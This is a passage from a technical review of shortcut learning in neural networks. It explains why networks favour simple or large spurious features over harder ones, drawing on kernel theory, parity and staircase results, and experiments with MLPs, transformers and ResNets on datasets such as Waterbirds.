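Suppose one cluster contains 90% of the data and the other 10%, with *M* = 1 for both and *V* = 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1.0 and 0.2, so the network learns the large cluster's feature five times as fast. The final weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so that feature still has the larger weight after training. If the points lie much closer to their centres, with *V* = 0.001, both weights are about 0.99, and cluster size hardly affects the final classifier. Lim and colleagues confirmed with a small nonlinear network that unequal clusters tilt the boundary only when the variance within them is substantial.

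The eigenvalue doesn't depend on the label, so, as in a one-layer network, the label determines how much there is to learn along an eigenfunction but not how fast the network learns it. The network learns the shortcut first here because many examples share it. If the shortcut also correlates strongly with the label, that is because most examples in each class have the same shortcut value.

The analysis also shows that spectral decoupling has limits. Puli and colleagues had argued that shortcut learning comes largely from the tendency of cross-entropy training to maximize the margin. Lim and colleagues prove that as spectral decoupling's penalty on outputs becomes very strong, the relative weights of the features in a linear network approach those from squared-error training. Squared-error training also gives the larger clusters more weight, so controlling the margin can't always remove the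 preference for them.

### Measuring availability in trained networks

To test their account on images, Lim and colleagues define two measures for any −1/+1 labelling *g* of the *n* training examples:

predictability = yᵀg / n

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Here *y* contains the true labels, *K* is the kernel measured on the training examples, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of *K*'s squared entries. Predictability equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the predictivity of *g*, but the researchers list *p* itself. Availability is high when *g* lies mostly along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

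They measured both in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, using the Waterbirds and CelebA photographs. The shortcut labelling had higher availability than the true labels on both datasets, as the theory predicts, but the gaps were only around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's test predictions matched the shortcut labelling only about one percentage point more often on Waterbirds, and by a smaller margin on CelebA.

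The choice of labelling also weakens this test. Lim and colleagues gave each group of images the label that the network most often chose for it in its test predictions. For Waterbirds, this meant labelling only waterbirds on water as waterbirds. A labelling built from the network's predictions will naturally agree with them. The network was also almost evenly split on waterbirds on land, classifying 47% of them as waterbirds.

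Their more controlled experiments are more informative. Enlarging a patch in the corner of handwritten digit images from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels raised the patch's availability. This fits the linear theory, in which a larger feature has a larger eigenvalue. Strengthening the correlation between a shortcut and the true label also raised availability. The measure therefore depends partly on correlation, and a high value doesn't by itself show that a feature is intrinsically easy.

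On coloured digits, the shortcut had higher availability, but the network followed it more closely than the true labels only early in training. The network eventually reached about 92% accuracy on test images where colour no longer predicted the digit, compared with over 98% for a network trained on the original digits. As in the worked example with A and B, the feature the network learned first was not the one it relied on most at the end.

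In another experiment, two ResNet-18 networks were trained to tell cats from dogs on the same images, in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. The network that started from random weights relied on colour, while the one pretrained on ImageNet, which includes cats and dogs, relied mainly on species. The true labels also had higher availability in the pretrained network. The kernel can explain why the networks differed because it depends on their starting weights. Agreement and covariance in the raw input don't explain it, since they were the same for both networks.

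Availability can also wrongly predict which feature a network learns. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from random weights. It first classified nearly every image as a landbird, the more common class. The background had lower availability than the true labels throughout, yet the network's final predictions matched the background more closely than they matched the birds.

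### The feature must already be there

In each of these theories, the feature is available from the start of training, so the network only has to increase the weight on something it can already compute. In the linear network, the feature is a direction in the input. In gradient starvation and the kernel account, it comes from the network's outputs or derivatives before training has changed them much. The same is true of the kernel theorem that Hermann and colleagues proved for ReLU networks in 2023.

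If a feature's covariance with the label is zero, the equation for the two-layer linear network becomes

τ da/dt = −2λa²

and its weight shrinks towards zero. This is what happens to each of the two bits in an XOR, even when the XOR itself matches every label. A nonlinear network can learn the XOR by building an intermediate feature that does correlate with the label, but the covariances of the original bits can't predict how long that will take. A fixed kernel can include the XOR among its eigenfunctions, in which case the eigenvalue already reflects how accessible that combination of bits is to the network. Ranking features by such an eigenvalue brings difficulty back in through the kernel.

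## What happens when a feature has no simple correlation with the label?

A feature can match every label even though none of the bits it depends on is correlated with the label. The table shows this for the XOR of two bits. All values are −1 or +1, so the correlation of a bit with the label is the average of their product.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | label *y* (the XOR) | *x*₁ × *y* | *x*₂ × *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
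| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| | | average | 0 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally common, neither *x*₁ nor *x*₂ alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it, because *y* = −*x*₁*x*₂.

### Every smaller set of bits is uninformative

In this coding, the parity of *k* bits is their product, apart from a possible change of sign. Suppose the label is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ and a learner guesses *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. Every squared bit is 1, so multiplying the guess by the label leaves *x*₄, which averages zero. The guess *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₅ leaves *x*₄*x*₅, which also averages zero. A guess with three of the four bits right therefore has zero correlation with the label, the same as a guess with none right. By the same argument, only the exact set of bits has a nonzero correlation for any *k*.

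This result holds only if the bits are independent and each takes its two values equally often. If each bit of an XOR were +1 in 75% of examples, each would have a correlation of about 0.45 with the label, ignoring the sign. Some of the positive results on learning parities use such uneven inputs.

Suppose a dataset contains a single bit that agrees with the label 80% of the time, and four other bits whose parity agrees with it 90% of the time. The single bit has a correlation of 0.6 with the label and the parity has a correlation of 0.8, but any one, two or three of the parity's bits have a correlation of 0. If we rank features by agreement with the label, the parity comes first. If we rank the input bits by their covariance with the label, the single bit comes first and we can't detect the parity at all. In the Binary Features experiment, a network with 256 training examples favoured a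 linear feature that agreed with the label 80% of the time over an XOR that agreed with it 90% of the time.

### What a gradient can reveal about a parity

With squared error, the gradient for a weight *w* is the average of −(*y* − *f*) × ∂*f*/∂*w*, where *f* is the network's output. The labels affect the gradient only through the average of *y* × ∂*f*/∂*w*, which measures how the label varies with a function of the input. Theorists call such a measurement a correlational statistical query, in which the learner chooses a function *g* and receives the average of *y* × *g*, accurate to within a tolerance τ.

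Each answer rules out few parities. The parities are uncorrelated with one another, so if *g* has an average square of 1, the squares of its correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can then have a correlation with *g* larger than the tolerance τ in absolute value. If the true parity isn't one of these, zero is an acceptable answer, and the learner can eliminate only these candidates.

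The earlier example of three relevant bits among 50 has 19,600 candidate sets. With a tolerance of 0.1, one query eliminates at most 100 of them, so the learner may need nearly 200 queries. With ten relevant bits, there are about 10 billion candidate sets, and the learner may need 100 million queries. The number of queries grows roughly as *n*ᵏ for a parity of *k* out of *n* bits, while the number of examples needed to identify the parity grows only as *k* log *n*.

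Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that Gaussian elimination avoids this problem when every label is correct. It treats each example as an equation in odd-and-even arithmetic and finds the parity quickly. Even a small fraction of wrong labels makes this method fail, and researchers believe that every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*. A parity that agrees with only 90% of labels is therefore probably hard to find by any method once *k* is large.

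### Hidden progress

Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks can learn small parities. They trained fully connected networks, transformers and several unusual architectures on parities of *k* = 2 to 4 bits out of *n* = 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every architecture succeeded in at least a fifth of runs, although a few needed larger batches. The number of training steps grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, which is close to the theoretical limit. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for most of training and then rose suddenly.

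A hidden unit can find the bits that determine the label because it learns only from the inputs that switch it on. Suppose the input has five bits, each ±1, the label *y* is *x*₁*x*₂, and a ReLU unit starts with all its weights at 1. The unit is on when at least three bits are +1. Over all 32 inputs, no single bit correlates with the label. Over the 16 inputs that switch the unit on, the average of a bit times *y* is 3/8 for *x*₁ and *x*₂, and −1/8 for each of the other three bits. A gradient step that rewards agreement with the label therefore raises the weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ and lowers the rest.

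The difference between relevant and irrelevant bits shrinks as the parity gets longer. Barak and colleagues show that, from this starting point, it is proportional to *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2). An average over *B* examples has a random error of about 1/√*B*, so detecting the difference in one step takes about *n*^(*k*−1) examples. With 50 input bits, that is 2,500 examples for a three-bit parity and 6.25 million for a five-bit parity, ignoring constant factors.

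With smaller batches, the weights drift steadily towards the solution over many steps while the accuracy stays flat, which Barak and colleagues call hidden progress. They give several reasons to think the network isn't searching at random. None of a million runs succeeded almost immediately, as some would in a random search. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples took similar amounts of time. Widening very wide networks further also sped up learning only a little, whereas a random search would speed up in proportion to the number of units searching.

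The long plateau makes it hard to interpret experiments in which a network seems to ignore a parity. The network may have learned an easier feature instead, or training may have stopped before progress on the parity showed in the network's accuracy, and the parity's correlation with the label is the same in both cases.

Barak and colleagues also show that the kernel theories in the previous section can't explain how a small network learns a parity. The number of dimensions a fixed kernel needs to represent every *k*-bit parity well grows roughly as *n*ᵏ and is far larger than the number of weights in their smaller networks.

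### When simpler correlations lead to harder ones

The staircase functions described earlier are easier to learn than parities because they also contain simpler terms. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares the targets *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ and *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃. Both depend on three hidden bits out of *d*, and a linear method with fixed features needs on the order of *d*³ examples to learn either. A two-layer network can learn the second, but not the first, from a number of examples proportional to *d*.

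The term *z*₁ correlates directly with the target, so the network can learn it at once. Some hidden units then switch on mainly when *z*₁ = +1. On those inputs, *z*₁*z*₂ equals *z*₂, so *z*₂ now has a correlation with the target that affects the gradient. Once units respond to both bits, the network can learn *z*₃ in the same way.

A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit that hasn't appeared before. For example, *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₃*z*₄ has the property, but *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₃*z*₄ doesn't, because its last term introduces two new bits. Abbe and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer network can learn a target from about *d* examples in a single pass through the data only if the target has this property. The property is also sufficient, apart from rare exceptions in which symmetry stops the network from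 making progress.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to targets with larger leaps. A target's leap is the largest number of new bits that the network must learn at once, which is 1 for a staircase and *k* for a *k*-bit parity. They conjecture that training time grows roughly as *d* to the power of the leap, or as *d*² if the leap is 1, and prove a version of this for certain targets with Gaussian inputs.

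The leap depends on which correlations are zero, not on how strong the others are. A staircase whose single terms are weak but present still has a leap of 1. A strong correlation at the top of the staircase does not reduce the leap if the lower steps are missing.

### A theorem about a shortcut and an XOR

These results concern one target at a time. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a parity competing with a simpler feature. Each input has *d* bits. The label is always the XOR of the first two bits, and the third bit is a shortcut that matches the label in a fraction 1 − λ of examples. The remaining bits are random.

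The XOR's correlation with the label is 1 and the shortcut's is 1 − 2λ, so the XOR always ranks first under the agreement reading. Under the covariance reading, the shortcut ranks first.

LaBonte and Muthukumar study a two-layer ReLU network that trains both layers on fresh batches of examples with cross-entropy loss. Their proof makes these main assumptions as *d* grows:

- The starting weights have a small overall size θ, and the learning rate η is small too.
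- The number of hidden units grows faster than log⁵ *d* but no faster than some power of *d*.
- Each batch has far more than *d* log⁶(*d*)/θ² examples.
- The fraction λ of examples that contradict the shortcut shrinks faster than 1/log *d*.

Under these conditions, the network almost certainly follows the shortcut after on the order of log(*d*)/η steps or slightly fewer. Its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% where it doesn't. *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proved that a similar network can learn the XOR from about *d* examples, up to logarithmic factors, when there is no shortcut. With a suitable starting size, LaBonte and Muthukumar's network is trained on about as many examples and still doesn't learn the XOR.

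Training goes through three stages.

| Stage | Approximate number of steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log *d*/*d*)/η | Each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight |
| Ib | log log *d*/η | The shortcut weights grow exponentially until they determine nearly every prediction |
| II | (log *d*/log log *d* + log(1/θ))/η | The shortcut weights grow more slowly and the XOR weights hardly grow |

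In stage Ib, the weights on the XOR also grow exponentially, and nothing suppresses them yet. But the shortcut gets a much larger push at the start, because its bit correlates directly with the label. The push towards the XOR is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, ignoring logarithms, which is 100 for 10,000 input bits. The push towards the shortcut is proportional to ½ − λ, half the shortcut's correlation with the label, so a stronger correlation makes the network learn the shortcut faster, as the covariance reading predicts.

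In stage II, the network already classifies most examples correctly and with confidence, so these examples produce little gradient. Gradient starvation involves the same loss of training signal, but here the network still has to construct the neglected feature.

The last assumption limits what the theorem can show about the agreement reading, because the shortcut's correlation approaches 1 as *d* grows. The two features become almost equally predictive, so ignoring the XOR reduces the network's average accuracy very little. The theorem also covers only a limited number of steps, so it doesn't rule out that the network learns the XOR later.

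### When the shortcut fails more often

If the shortcut fails in a fixed fraction λ of examples, LaBonte and Muthukumar expect the network to learn the XOR eventually. The shortcut weights stop growing when the network gives a probability of 1 − λ to the label that the shortcut indicates, because the gradients from examples that contradict the shortcut then cancel the gradients from those that agree with it. With λ = 0.1, this probability is 90%, which matches how often the shortcut is correct.

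At this point, all the examples still favour the XOR. The 90% that agree with the shortcut each contribute only 10% of their maximum gradient, and the 10% that contradict it each contribute 90%, so the total signal is 18% of its maximum. With λ = 0.01, the total is only about 2%.

For one idealised hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time at which the weight on the XOR overtakes the weight on the shortcut:

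τ* = ln(√γ/w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ).

Here w₀ is the XOR weight when the shortcut weight levels off, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.001, the crossing takes about 18 units of time for λ = 0.1, 84 for λ = 0.01 and 570 for λ = 0.001. A stronger shortcut delays learning of the XOR even though the XOR's correlation with the label is 1 throughout. The formula is less reliable for weak shortcuts. It also predicts slow learning as λ approaches ½, because it ties the unit's output weight to its shortcut weight, but networks learn the XOR readily when there is no shortcut.

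Simulations with 100 input bits and ten hidden units agree with the general picture. When the shortcut failed often enough, its weights grew and then shrank, and several units started to learn the XOR around step 500. Some units kept responding to the shortcut while others responded to the XOR, so the network retained the shortcut. In similar simulations with 50 hidden units, the network eventually classified both groups of examples correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar don't have a full proof for this case.

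### How long a parity can a network learn?

Paren tested larger parities in two architectures, a three-layer fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and a small transformer with three blocks. Half of the *d* bits in each feature matter and half are noise. Paren averaged at least five runs for each setting, and training lasted either 10,000 steps or about 320 passes over the dataset.

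| Network and training | Training examples | Longest bit string learned reliably | Possible sets of relevant bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 10,000 steps | 8,000 | 16 | 12,870 |
| MLP, 10,000 steps | 80,000 | 22 | 705,432 |
| Transformer, 10,000 steps | 8,000 | 16 | 12,870 |
| Transformer, 10,000 steps | new examples at every step | 10 | 252 |
| Transformer, 3,000 steps | 2,400 | 14 | 3,432 |
| Transformer, 300,000 steps | 240,000 | 20 | 184,756 |

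Every parity in the table agrees with all the labels, but none of its individual bits is correlated with them in the distribution that generates the data. The agreement reading and the covariance reading therefore each give all of these parities the same value, whether or not the network learned them. Whether it did depended on the length of the parity, the amount of data, the architecture and the training time.

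Success on 16 bits also shows that the networks hadn't memorised the examples. The 8,000 examples cover about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings, yet both networks classified new strings perfectly.

### More varied data can slow a transformer

In the fourth row of the table, the transformer surprisingly did worst when it had an unlimited supply of examples. Paren's results for 18-bit strings help explain why. Each run lasted at most 10,000 steps with 256 examples per step, so a larger dataset meant fewer passes over each example.

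| Training examples | Maximum passes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 107 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 32 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised the data without learning the 18-bit parity. With 80,000, it failed to fit even the training examples in the time available. When Paren increased the number of training steps in proportion to the dataset, the transformer learned the parity perfectly from 80,000 examples.

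Some of the slowdown remained. On 22-bit strings, the transformer reached 90.4% training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77.1% with 240,000, even though it trained for ten times as many steps on the larger set. Starting with a tenth of the data and adding the rest late in training worked better than using it all from the start. Paren suggests that repeated examples may give the transformer a clearer gradient for finding the relevant bits, but did not measure the gradients.

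### Parities that compete

Paren then paired an 8-bit feature of predictivity 0.85 with a second feature of 6 to 12 bits and predictivity 0.5 to 1. Whenever the more predictive feature was wrong, the other was wrong too, so a network could gain nothing by combining them. The transformer and the MLP both used the more predictive feature once they had at least 80,000 examples. With less data, the transformer was slightly better at using the 8-bit feature when the second was unreliable, and the MLP was usually better at learning a longer, highly predictive feature.

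This result supports the agreement reading more than most of the evidence on parities does. No single bit of either feature correlated with the label, so neither feature had the early advantage that LaBonte and Muthukumar's shortcut has. Given enough data, predictivity determined which feature the network learned, at least for features no longer than 12 bits.

The experiment with six features had a different result. It used five weak features, each with a predictivity of 0.6 (a correlation of 0.2), and one strong feature that matched every label. If the weak features err independently, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time. Both networks trained for 100,000 steps on 8,000 examples and reached about 99.9% training accuracy. But when the weak features had 4 or 6 bits, neither network learned to use a strong feature of 10 bits or more, although both had learned 16-bit parities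 from the same number of examples when no other feature was present.

The weak features may have acted as shortcuts that let the networks fit part of the data and memorise the rest. They also added 20 or 30 bits to the input, so the networks had to find the strong feature among more bits. The results for 2-bit weak features suggest that these extra bits matter. Only one bit in each of those features is relevant, so it correlates directly with the label and should be the easiest shortcut to learn. Yet with these features, both networks could use a strong feature of up to 12 bits. Paren's design can't fully separate the two explanations.

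With new examples at every step, the MLP improved but the transformer often got worse. Across the experiments, the transformer did better than the MLP with unreliable features but worse with long ones. The transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and used dropout, weight decay and a lower learning rate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Paren chose sizes at which both networks succeeded on some parities and failed on others, and doesn't present the results as a contest.

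### Two rules that fit almost equally well

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped some of the bits at random before training. The networks had to learn the original rule from these noisy inputs.

Transformers did much better than LSTMs on two common test functions. On majority functions of three or five relevant bits, the median transformer out of 300 beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Both could learn the parity of four bits out of 20 from clean inputs, but only transformers learned it from noisy ones.

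If each input bit flips with probability *q*, the correlation of a *k*-bit parity with the label is multiplied by (1 − 2*q*)ᵏ. With *q* = 0.1, a single bit keeps 80% of its correlation but a four-bit parity keeps only 41%. The rule that best predicts the labels from noisy inputs is therefore often simpler than the rule that produced them. For parities and majorities of an odd number of bits, however, the original rule is still the best predictor.

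Peters and colleagues measure simplicity by sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Sensitivity is closely related to the correlations in this section. If *c* is a function's average product with the parity of a given set of bits, then

sensitivity = sum over all sets of (number of bits in the set × *c*²).

For a function with values −1 and +1, the squared correlations with the parities of all sets of bits add up to 1, so sensitivity is the average size of the sets, weighted by squared correlation. A single bit has a sensitivity of 1 and a four-bit parity has one of 4. The majority of three bits has a correlation of ½ with each bit and −½ with the parity of all three. Each bit contributes 1 × ¼ and the parity contributes 3 × ¼, so the sensitivity is 1.5.

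On 3,200 randomly generated functions, transformers usually reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy data but failed to learn the original rule. They did worse when the best rule for noisy data was much less sensitive than the original. In most of these cases the less sensitive rule was also more accurate on noisy data, so Peters and colleagues constructed a function for which the two rules were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in sensitivity. The transformers learned the less sensitive rule. LSTMs learned neither, because they overfitted the training examples.

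When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, some transformers learned the original rule, but only in a narrow range of settings. (The paper's abstract calls the term a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula in the main text rewards it, as the test requires.) The result is good evidence that the transformers' preference for simple functions caused the failure. The two rules agreed with the training labels about equally often, so agreement doesn't explain why the transformers learned one rather than the other.

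Even before training, transformers may favor functions that are insensitive to changes in single input bits. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost always computes a function for which some long inputs can have any single bit flipped without changing the output. Its experiments suggest that this bias persists after training.

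### Is difficulty just a lack of simple correlations?

A defender of the correlation-strength view could accept all these results and argue that difficulty is itself a lack of low-order correlation (correlation between the label and single bits or small sets of bits). A parity would then be hard only because every smaller set of its bits has zero correlation with the label. The staircase theorems support this argument, as does the early push in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis. Researchers can also calculate the leap from the target function and the input distribution, without training a network.

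But this version loses the simplicity that made the view attractive. It replaces one correlation per feature with a long list of correlations, and the number of bits each one involves can matter more than its strength. For example, a correlation of 0.6 with one bit can influence training sooner than a correlation of 0.8 with the parity of four bits. The view was supposed to make the six measures of difficulty unnecessary, but this version still needs one of them, the number of bits.

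The number of bits also depends on how the dataset represents the input. Suppose the label is *x*₁*x*₂ and the input lists *x*₁ and *x*₂. If the input instead lists *x*₁ and the product *x*₁*x*₂, it contains the same information, but the network can now copy the label from one input bit and needs a product to recover *x*₂. The feature *x*₁*x*₂ agrees with every label in both versions, but it is much easier to learn in the second.

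Even with the same representation and the same correlations in the data, the starting weights can determine whether a network learns a parity. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) considers parities of almost all the input bits, for which every smaller set of bits has zero correlation with the label. A two-layer ReLU network can learn these parities perfectly if each starting weight is randomly set to −1 or +1. The paper proves that a version of gradient descent with limited precision fails when the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve instead.

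The five-bit example suggests why the starting weights could matter so much. The majority of five bits has a correlation of 3/8 with the parity of all five, the same as with any single bit. A unit whose weights all have the same size can therefore respond to the parity of many bits before training, even though no smaller set of bits predicts the label. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) states more generally that a noisy form of gradient descent on a standard fully connected network can't learn a target in a reasonable time if the untrained network has no noticeable alignment with it.

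Whether a network can learn such a feature also depends on its architecture. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) found that small transformers can learn the parity of the bits at a few fixed, hidden positions. When the input specified which positions to use, they could learn to retrieve the bit at one position but not to compute the parity of two or three. Both tasks involved only a few bits, so the number of bits alone didn't determine the difficulty.

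The defence could still work if "correlation" meant correlation between the label and the functions that a particular network can already compute. This correlation would reflect the starting weights and the representation of the input, and it may well predict what the network learns first. But it measures how accessible the feature is to that network, which is what difficulty and availability were meant to capture. Calculating it also requires the network as well as the training data.

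## What happens when correlation strength and difficulty are varied separately?

If difficulty matters, changing it should change what a network learns even when every feature's correlation with the label stays the same. Two research groups built datasets that let them vary difficulty and correlation independently. In 2023, Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability, changing availability mainly through a feature's size in the input. In 2024, Qiu and colleagues varied predictivity and computational difficulty, using parities and staircase functions.

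### Separate controls for predictivity and availability

Each example in Hermann and colleagues' data starts with a label *y* of −1 or +1 and two hidden numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut and *z*_c for the core feature. A random generator draws the pair from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution:

(*z*ₛ, *z*_c) ~ N( (*y*μₛ, *y*μ_c), [1, σ; σ, 1] )

Each number is centred on +μ for positive examples and −μ for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The covariance σ sets how far the two numbers stray from their centres together. A feature's sign is the best guess it offers about the label, so its predictivity *p* is the probability that the sign matches *y*. The experimenters choose *p* and calculate the centre from it:

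μ = √2 erf⁻¹(2*p* − 1)

Here erf is the error function from statistics. A predictivity of 0.9 gives μ = 1.28, and 0.85 gives μ = 1.04.

The network never receives *z*ₛ and *z*_c directly. Its input has 100 coordinates, and each feature lies along its own random direction *w*:

*x* = αₛ*w*ₛ*z*ₛ + α_c*w*_c*z*_c

The amplification α scales a feature, which has the same effect as copying it into more coordinates. The other control, nesting, passes a feature through a chosen number of random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input, so a network has to undo those layers to recover the feature. Neither control changes *p*.

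To measure what a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues gave it 900 combinations of *z*ₛ and *z*_c, spaced evenly on a grid, and calculated

reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*ₛ)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*_c)| )

where *n* is 900 and *ŷ* is the network's answer, coded here as 0 or 1. Reliance is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature and 0 for one that follows both equally. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of a statistically optimal classifier on the same data.

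The correction can be large. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and σ = 0.6, the optimal classifier weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut, which gives a reliance of about −0.67. A network that relied on both features equally would therefore have a bias of about 0.67. A positive bias means the network relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but the core feature may still influence its answers more than the shortcut does.

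### Amplification, depth and nesting

Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and σ at 0.6, and amplified the shortcut up to 64 times as much as the core feature. Their standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units. They trained on 3,200 examples and averaged ten runs per setting.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was less predictive. The pattern held when the researchers changed σ to 0.4 or 0.8.

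At an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias. Hermann and colleagues also varied width in this experiment but drew a conclusion only about depth. In another test, with a ratio of 32 and equal predictivities, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than linear networks, which were relatively unbiased. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias.

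The linear result occurs because these inputs vary along only two directions, so with squared error and 3,200 examples there is one best linear rule. If a feature becomes 64 times as large, the best rule gives it 1/64 of the weight and makes the same predictions. A linear network that trains for long enough will reach the best rule at any amplification.

A penalty on large weights removes this protection, because a small feature needs a large weight. With uncorrelated features and a penalty of 1, squared-error training keeps half the ideal contribution of a feature with variance 1, but 94% of one with variance 16. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* shows that, in the general case, how much a regression model relies on a spurious feature depends on the strength of the penalty, the feature's covariance, and how much the feature still varies once the core feature is known.

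In the nesting experiment, Hermann and colleagues gave the two features equal amplitude and passed the core feature through additional random layers. The networks relied more on the shallower feature. The experiment used three runs per setting rather than ten, but it shows that availability has an effect independent of amplitude.

### Object size and photographs

Hermann and colleagues then turned the same pairs of numbers into images. A circle represented the shortcut and a square represented the core feature, and each feature's value set the colour of its shape. Both shapes appeared at random positions in a 224 × 224 image. The circle's area ranged from one to five times its base size of 400 pixels. When the features were equally predictive, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times its base size, the network was biased towards it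 even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

Researchers cannot set availability as exactly in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background matched the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. Networks that classified celebrity photographs as "attractive" or not depended similarly on whether the person was smiling.

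The excess could come from any advantage of the background other than predictivity, so the researchers also enlarged the birds, removed parts of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or covered it with noise. They trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. Networks generally classified conflicting images by the bird more often when the background was smaller or less clear. The changes also affected a classifier trained on the outputs of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

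Some of these changes probably reduced predictivity as well as availability. A background that is mostly removed or covered in heavy noise contains less information about whether the scene is land or water, so even an optimal classifier would use it less. The circles and squares are better evidence because enlarging a circle doesn't change its colour, and therefore doesn't change its predictivity.

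### What the kernel theorem proves

Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, using the neural tangent kernel. Their proof makes two further approximations. They shrink the spread within each class towards zero, so nearly every example is at its class centre, and they replace the part of the ReLU kernel that depends on the angle between two inputs with a quadratic function of that angle's cosine.

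The kernel for a linear network then has one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, and this eigenfunction is a weighted sum of the two inputs. The approximate ReLU kernel has this eigenfunction and a second one, whose value stays the same when both inputs change sign.

To test for bias, the researchers rescale one feature slightly and ask how much the shape of the network's prediction function changes, ignoring its overall size. In the linear network, rescaling only multiplies the single eigenfunction by a constant, so the shape doesn't change and both sensitivities are zero. In the ReLU network, the contributions of the two eigenfunctions can change by different amounts, which does alter the shape. The difference between the network's sensitivities to the two features is

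|ζₛ| − |ζ_c| = *C* × (αₛ²μₛ² − α_c²μ_c²)

where *C* is positive. The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of αμ. This product is the covariance between the feature's value in the input and the label, so the theorem supports the covariance reading.

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The first eight derivatives with respect to the rescaling are the same for both features, and the formula describes the ninth. Small changes in scale would barely affect the predictions.

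"Unbiased" also has a narrow meaning here, because the linear network still favors larger features. In terms of the original numbers, its prediction is proportional to αₛ²μₛ*z*ₛ + α_c²μ_c*z*_c. If the two features have equal μ and one is four times as large, the larger one gets 16 times the weight. This agrees with the linear learning equations, in which a difference in amplitude alone produced an almost total preference between two perfect features. The linear networks in the experiments were relatively unbiased because their best weights were determined by the real spread within the classes, which the theorem's approximation removes.

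Shrinking the spread also makes both features perfectly predictive. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked the formula by simulation with the exact ReLU kernel, but the standard deviation was only 0.01 and the smallest class centre was 0.1, ten standard deviations from zero. The theorem and simulation therefore can't show how a network trades amplitude against a difference in error rates. The evidence on that trade-off comes from the trained networks.

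### Separate controls for predictivity and computation

Qiu and colleagues compute the core feature from one group of bits and the shortcut from another, and fill the rest of the input with random bits. The core feature matches the label in every example, while the shortcut matches it in a fraction *p* of examples, which they call the confounder strength. They set the difficulty of each feature by choosing a longer or shorter parity or staircase function.

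In the main experiments, Qiu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, using new examples at every step. They counted the epochs (here, blocks of 10,000 examples) the network took to learn the core feature. They considered the feature learned when the network's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with it, equivalent to 97.5% accuracy, on data where the shortcut was no longer informative.

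Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Raising *p* had little effect on the learning time until about 0.8, after which the time increased steeply. The network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even with *p* = 0.99.

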